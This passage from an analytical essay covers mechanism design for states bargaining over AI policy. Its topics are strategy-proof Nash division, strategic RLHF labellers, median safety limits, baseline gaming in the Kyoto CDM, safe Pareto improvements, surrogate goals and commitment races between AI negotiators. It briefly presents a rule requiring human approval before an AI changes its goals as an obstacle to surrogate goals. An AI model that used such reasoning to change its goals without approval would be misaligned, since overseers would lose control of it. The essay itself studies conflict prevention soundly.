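In the example with computing and data, B gets 60 when A is present and would get 100 without A. A therefore keeps 60% of its computing time, which is worth 36 to it. If A pretends to share B's priorities, it receives a bundle worth 66.1 but reduces B's payoff to 50.8. It then keeps only 50.8% of the bundle, which is worth 33.6.

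With two parties, A's final payoff is its own utility times B's reported utility, divided by what B would get without A. A cannot change the divisor, and the Nash solution maximises the product, so A does best when the solver uses A's true preferences, even if B lies.

With equal weights, each party gets at least half of its Nash utility when there are two parties, and at least 44% when there are three. The guarantee never falls below 1/e, or about 37%, however many parties there are. Cole and colleagues also proved that no strategy-proof procedure can guarantee more than 75% with two parties, and that this limit falls towards 50% as the number of parties grows.

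The loss can be large even when nobody would have lied. If two equally weighted states, A and B, divide 100 identical units, each gets 25 and the procedure discards 50. If the founders give A three times B's weight, B loses a larger fraction of its Nash share. A keeps 63% of its share and gets 47.2 units, while B keeps 42% and gets 10.5.

The procedure rests on several assumptions that may not hold for rival states. It assumes that getting nothing is worth zero, so it leaves out no-deal payoffs. Two states that could each get 30 without a deal would refuse one that gave them 25 each. The states must also believe that the discarded computing time is gone for good. Once the procedure has run, both would gain by dividing that time between them, and if they expect to do so, honesty may no longer be their best strategy.

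The bigger difficulty is that AI policies are usually indivisible. Cole and colleagues assume that the goods can be split into arbitrarily small pieces, that 60% of a bundle is worth 60% as much as the whole, and that each party cares only about its own bundle. A policy that prevents a pandemic protects both states or neither, so the solver cannot withhold 40% of the protection from A alone. It could deploy the policy with 60% probability, but B would lose just as much as A. Rival states also care about what the other side receives. If A wants B to have less computing time, discarding some of B's share benefits A and gives it a new reason to lie.

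The procedure could still divide separate benefits, such as computing time or revenue from the system, after the states had agreed on a common policy. Cole and colleagues designed another procedure that comes much closer to the Nash solution when many bidders compete for a few items. They had in mind cases such as Czechoslovakia's sale of 1,491 state firms to its citizens in the early 1990s. Bargaining between a few states over many provisions is nearly the opposite.

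### Medians for human feedback and safety limits

Similar trade-offs appear when developers train AI systems on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers compare pairs of outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers answer strategically. With one existing method, a single dishonest labeller can make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeller gives their other preferences more influence by exaggerating their preference for a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

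They also proved that, without further assumptions, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the greatest possible total utility when there are k labellers. For two states, that is at most half. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either always follow the same labeller or always choose between the same two options. This guarantee concerns the sum of the parties' utilities, so it is not directly comparable with Cole and colleagues' guarantee, which compares each party's result with its Nash utility.

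Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial remedy that estimates how much each labeller values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. A labeller above the median gains nothing by exaggerating upwards, because doing so doesn't move the median. The method is only approximately strategy-proof because the estimates are uncertain, but its chosen policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow.

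This remedy assumes that a policy can set each feature to any level without affecting the others. That assumption fails when two states divide 100 units, because every unit for A is one less for B. The method also needs a large group of labellers, far more than a handful of governments.

Medians are better suited to safety limits. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory to decisions throughout AI development, and note that taking the median of the minimum safety standards that different stakeholders want limits strategic voting. Suppose five stakeholders would accept yearly accident risks of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 in a million, so the median is 3. If the most tolerant stakeholder claims 100 instead of 10, the average rises from 4.2 to 22.2, but the median does not change. With the median, honesty is best for every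 stakeholder as long as each prefers limits closer to its own ideal.

Two states need a third number to make a median, and the founders could supply one as a default. If A wants a limit of 1, B wants 10 and the default is 3, the result is 3. If both want a limit above the default, the result is the lower of their two requests. Neither state gains by lying. But the default works much like a disagreement point, so the states have a strong reason to argue over it before they report anything.

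Real specifications also contain many limits that depend on each other. A strict limit on accidents may be incompatible with a strict limit on cost, even if each is the median of what stakeholders want. Bachmann and colleagues treat choosing safety measures and their thresholds together as an open problem.

### What public specifications can expose

The OAA would keep separate version histories for the world-model and the stakeholders' preferences. Davidad noted that a preference model has to be updated whenever its underlying world-model changes. ARIA later required the teams it funded for this work to publish their results and software openly, partly so that several parties could check claims about whether AI systems comply with international norms.

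These records would make some lies harder. A state that claimed a high no-deal payoff would need a world-model to support the claim, so reviewers could ask how many chips it has and whether its power stations could run them. They could look for contradictions, such as a model that predicts disaster from an AI race in one part and an easy victory in another. They would also notice if a state doubled its estimate of its own chances a week before the solver ran. Over a long deployment, they could compare each state's forecasts with what happened.

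Lying about preferences is also risky, because the AI system will act on the specification. A state that pretends to want satellite data may receive satellite data it doesn't need. The elicitors search for futures that meet a state's stated goals but that the state would hate. If the stated goals are false, the elicitors could miss the outcomes the state most wants to avoid.

A version history can't show whether a government sincerely holds the values it reports, because there is no outside fact to check against a claim that a province matters more than a trade route. A lie told consistently from the beginning looks the same as an honest preference, and states could use their own AI systems to keep a false specification consistent. Reviewers can record that A and B disagree about the chip design, but they can't tell from the record whether A has secretly tested it.

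Openness can even help a party misreport its preferences. A needs to know B's priorities to copy them, and could read exactly what they are in a public specification. The founders could reduce this problem by having all parties submit sealed specifications and opening them together. That would conflict with the OAA's process of drafting, review and revision, because a state could use any correction after the opening to respond strategically to what it had read.

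## Rules and commitments outside the bargaining formula

The OAA's version histories would leave a dated record of what each state could do. The founders could use this record to set the disagreement point as of a past date, so that nothing a state did afterward would affect its share.

### Taking the baseline from a past date

Suppose the founders choose a date on which states A and B would each have had 20 without a deal. The solver proposes (50, 50), and its proposal stays the same if A later prepares sabotage that would leave A with 15 and B with 0, so a state gains nothing from threats it makes after that date.

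But A keeps whatever it took before the date. If A had already seized a province worth 10 units from B, the disagreement point would be (30, 10) and the split (60, 40). A would want a date after the conquest, and B would want one before it. Each has 10 units at stake, so they would also bargain over the date.

A fixed date also ignores legitimate growth. If B builds up its industry until it could get 60 alone, it will reject an offer of 50. The founders could keep B in by using a more recent date, but states that expect this have a reason to influence payoffs before they are measured. Say the founders announce that they will measure payoffs next January. A threat alone would not affect the measurement, so A would have to carry out the sabotage it might otherwise only threaten, and keep it going until January. This would lower A's payoff by 5 units and B's by 20 while it lasts, but it would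 add 7.5 units to A's share of the deal.

Climate policy offers a documented case of this kind of gaming. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned credits for keeping emissions below a baseline. Polluters in rich countries bought the credits to meet their targets. Some projects were at factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Its production creates HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide.

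Destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, according to Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*. The equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run. The largest of the 12 projects they studied was expected to earn 10.4 million credits a year, which required destroying less than 900 tonnes of the gas. By July 2015, 19 HFC-23 projects had received credits for 540 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about a third of all CDM credits.

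A plant could therefore profit from making more waste to destroy. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* recounts that the Kyoto governments acknowledged in 2005 that crediting new plants could raise production of both HCFC-22 and HFC-23. Existing plants seem to have responded to the incentive. The campaign group EIA (2010) described evidence from the plants' own filings that two plants produced HFC-23 at a higher rate when they could claim credits than when they could not, and that several plants' yearly HCFC-22 output matched the amount eligible for credits.

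Munnings and colleagues dispute how much harm this did. Other CDM rules were strict and denied plants credit for some real reductions. In the 12 projects, all in China and Mexico, the researchers found that these uncredited reductions probably nearly offset the undeserved credits. Errors can offset each other this way across a carbon market, but not in a single bargain between two states. If a baseline overstates A's no-deal payoff by 10 units, B loses 5 units, and a mistake in another bargain doesn't compensate B.

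Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, proposed an ambitious emission benchmark as the baseline. The founders could similarly estimate each state's no-deal payoff from the population and resources of comparable states. State A could not then lower state B's benchmark by sabotaging B, though a state whose real fallback is much better than its benchmark might still refuse to join.

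### Simulating no deal without coercion

Davidad's limited version of the random dictator baseline already relies on an imagined world, one without superintelligence. The founders could go further and use the OAA's world-model to simulate a world with no deal and no coercion:

1. List the actions each state could take if there were no deal.
2. Remove the coercive ones from every state's options.
3. Predict what the states would do with the options that remain.
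4. Calculate each state's expected utility from the result, and use these numbers as the disagreement point.

If the list of coercive acts includes sabotage, the simulation gives (20, 20) instead of (15, 0), and A gains nothing from the threat. Other acts are harder to classify, and the table shows that a single entry in the list can make a large difference.

| Disputed act | No-deal payoffs with the act | No-deal payoffs without it | A's share with → without |
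|---|---|---|---|
| B's threat to retaliate if A invades | (20, 20) | (35, 5) | 50 → 65 |
| A's sanctions on B for an earlier annexation | (18, 12) | (20, 20) | 53 → 50 |
| A's race to build powerful AI alone | (40, 10) | (20, 20) | 65 → 50 |

If the simulation removes B's retaliation but not A's invasion, A invades and B loses the protection that deterrence gave it. If it removes the sanctions but lets B keep the annexed land, it rewards the annexation. Classifying racing as coercion rather than ordinary competition makes a difference of 15 units to each state.

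One possible test, close to Diffractor's first repair of the CoCo value, is whether a state would still take an action if the threat of it could not influence anybody. This test would exclude A's sabotage, but also any retaliation that left B worse off than not retaliating. It would still allow B's attack on A's AI race in the earlier example, because B gained from the attack itself, yet many people would call bombing a data centre coercive.

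The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force and allows self-defence. Applying it would exclude the invasion and keep B's right to resist, but would leave the status of sanctions and AI races open. If the two states' representatives settle these cases while setting the agenda, they will negotiate with their real no-deal payoffs in mind, so the threats that the list was supposed to exclude could shape it. A weighted majority vote would favour whoever had the most votes, while an outside panel would need both states to accept its rulings on acts they might deny.

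Even with an agreed list, nobody could check the simulation against real events, because the simulated world never happens. If reviewers could narrow each state's no-deal payoff only to between 15 and 25, A's share could be anything from 45 to 55.

### Making a failed bargain less costly

Another approach is to let threats influence the deal but try to reduce the harm if no deal is reached. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. The parties bargain as if conflict were as harmful as before, but agree to make it less harmful in practice.

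Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default both send troops, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. The payoffs are:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | (−3, −3) | (2, 0) |
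| **Aliceland refrains** | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war, which is worth −3 to each. Their parliaments could instead order the commissions to leave the troops at home but treat conflicting demands as if they were still worth −3 to each country. The commissions then face the same choices with the same stakes, so they should choose as they would have before. But without troops, conflicting demands are actually worth 1 to each country.

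In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out once in 16 cases. The new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't have to know these odds to agree, because none of the four outcomes gets worse. They do have to assume that the commissions will treat two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send troops against an unarmed rival.

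Surrogate goals apply the idea to threats. A party gives its negotiator an extra goal that the party itself doesn't care about, so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of something the party values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post.

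In the running example, A threatens B's power grid. B could build a worthless beacon and program its AI negotiator to treat losing the beacon as equally bad as losing the grid. If destroying the beacon would leave A slightly better off than attacking the grid would, A does better to threaten the beacon. The table leaves out that small difference and uses an assumed 20% chance that talks fail.

| | Deal | Real result if talks fail | Expected payoffs |
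|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | (50, 50) | (20, 20) | (44, 44) |
| A threatens the grid | (57.5, 42.5) | (15, 0) | (49, 34) |
| A threatens the beacon | (57.5, 42.5) | (15, 20) | (49, 38) |

The beacon saves B 20 units whenever talks fail, but it doesn't change the deal. A still gains 7.5 units from its threat because B's negotiator concedes exactly as much as before. If B conceded less to threats against the beacon, A would go back to threatening the grid.

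Surrogate goals would add little to a solver that always finds an agreement. They could help in a crisis before the solver runs, or after stakeholders reject a policy. They would also fit badly with the OAA's reporting rules, because a reviewer would have good reason to treat B's attachment to the beacon as a false preference. B would need to declare the goal openly and keep it out of the deployed policy, because the system might otherwise waste resources guarding the beacon. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, notes in a 2026 research agenda that the party only has to respond to threats against the surrogate as it would to threats against its real goals, and need not change its preferences in general.

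It is hard to prove that a negotiator follows an altered goal, especially if it is a human government. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore studied commitments that others can check by watching what happens. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim it by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, they share control, which is worth 2 to each. If both send their navies, they go to war, which is worth −10 to each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

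The countries can agree to play this game on paper first and then take real actions that depend on the result. The plan changes each original payoff v to 0.6v + 2. A country that would have won still gets 5, but the loser now gets 2 instead of 0, and joint control is worth 3.2 to each. If both countries choose navies, the formula gives −4, which they could produce with an even chance of war or joint control. The paper lists −5.5 for this outcome, which doesn't fit its formula. With either figure, a real risk of war remains, so the countries have the same reasons as before to avoid a clash.

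*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version that replaces the disaster with a payment. Two drivers play Chicken on paper, where a crash gives each −9 and swerving together gives each 3. In reality, they both swerve whatever the paper result, then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff from the paper game. If they crash on paper, they have 24 units in total to give away, which go to an outsider who bought the right to them beforehand. An outsider who expects each driver to refuse to swerve one time in six would pay up to two-thirds of a unit for that right, and the drivers share the price. Rival states would need someone who could make them pay after a crash on paper, which may be as hard as enforcing any other agreement between them.

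### When each state has a reason to join

A state might fear that its rival will demand more once it knows that a failed bargain will do less damage. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, look for conditions under which each party would still agree to limit the damage. They model bargaining strategies as computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy. If the defaults clash, each program lists outcomes it would accept instead of the conflict, and the programs switch to an outcome on both lists.

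For example, suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Not meeting is worth 0 to both. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, nobody meets, but if the assistants are programs that renegotiate, they can still settle on slot 3.

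Under the researchers' assumptions, every party prefers a program that guarantees it at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least, a payoff of 1 in this example. Each party can safely offer a fallback that leaves its rival no better off than giving in completely would, because the rival then has no reason to hold out for the fallback.

The result has several conditions:

- Each party can read the other's program exactly, including how it would have responded to other programs.
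- The parties know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently.
- Each is certain that its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the safe fallback to its list.
- When two programs seem equally good to a party, it chooses the one that accepts more outcomes.
- The rule for choosing among outcomes on both lists never makes anybody worse off when the parties add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone.

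The guarantee may be small. When A and B divide 100 units, one efficient split gives A nothing and another gives B nothing, so the guarantee is (0, 0). That would help if both states had armed and a breakdown gave them (−5, −5), but not if it gave them (15, 0). The guarantee would be higher on the frontier where Diskin and Felsenthal's reference point was (30, 30), but DiGiovanni and colleagues use that point only as a minimum after the parties' demands clash, so it doesn't change the agreed split.

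The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists further problems. The published algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Another problem is what a party must show to persuade others that the SPI has not made it greedier. Under one standard, the party must demand the same share whether or not its rival joins. A state that always demands 60% would meet this standard, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that its rival would stay out. A stricter standard would exclude such a state, and researchers disagree about whether it is necessary.

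States may also want different SPIs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9. SPIs were available much more often when players could pay each other, but choosing among them also tended to be harder because payments let players redistribute the gains. Choosing an SPI is then another bargaining problem, with the original game as its disagreement point.

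The Center plans to test whether AI models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs later, to study when agents would choose to join one, and to prepare for AI systems to do more of this research. It worries that developers could block SPIs by accident. For example, a seemingly sensible rule that an AI must never change its goals without human approval would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a war that had left no one able to give approval.

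### Refusing to reward threats

All the stakeholders could promise in advance never to concede anything to a threat. If A believed them, it would have no reason to spend resources on making one.

The CDM's board had trouble making a similar refusal believable. Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that better baselines would not have solved this problem. Suppose a new plant would emit 100 units of greenhouse gas without abatement equipment and 10 with it, while the developer's next-best project would emit 5. The board would rather the developer didn't build the plant. But once the plant exists, it will emit 100 units if the board refuses credits and 10 if the board grants them, so the board grants them. The developer expects this and builds the plant, so emissions are 10 instead of 5.

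B is in a similar position once A has prepared its sabotage. B gets 42.5 if it concedes and nothing if it refuses, so A can expect B to concede regardless of what it promised earlier. Calel argues that repeating the game would not help the board, because the board has no better choice than to pay when a developer always builds. That seems too strong if developers have any doubt about whether the board will pay. By refusing a few early projects, the board might persuade later developers that it would refuse theirs too.

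The promise would be believable only if the stakeholders bound themselves before A invested in the threat, and A knew they had. If each promised to approve whatever the solver proposed from a threat-free baseline, the others could check its vote, but secret concessions would be harder to detect. B could vote as promised and still buy A off with a favourable trade agreement that doesn't mention the sabotage. If A harmed B covertly, someone would have to prove it before the founders could exclude the damage from the baseline.

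The greater danger is that both states sincerely commit to different ideas of fairness. Suppose A thinks its lead in AI entitles it to 60 units, while B regards that lead as coercion and will accept no less than 50. No split satisfies both, so they get 20 each. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each commit to demanding 60% before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if their demands conflicted, but its rival could then exploit that promise by demanding more.

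Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes accepting an unfair offer reduces the loss. If B accepts A's demand for 60 slightly less than 75% of the time, A expects just under 60 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.25 = 50 and B expects about 35. Their combined expected total is about 85 units, compared with 40 if B always refused. But about one bargain in four still fails, even though neither state was trying to exploit the other.

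An SPI could make those failures less harmful if the commitments allow one. The Center's agenda warns that surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. Founders who want both protections may therefore have to agree on what follows a failed bargain before they commit anyone to refusing a threat.
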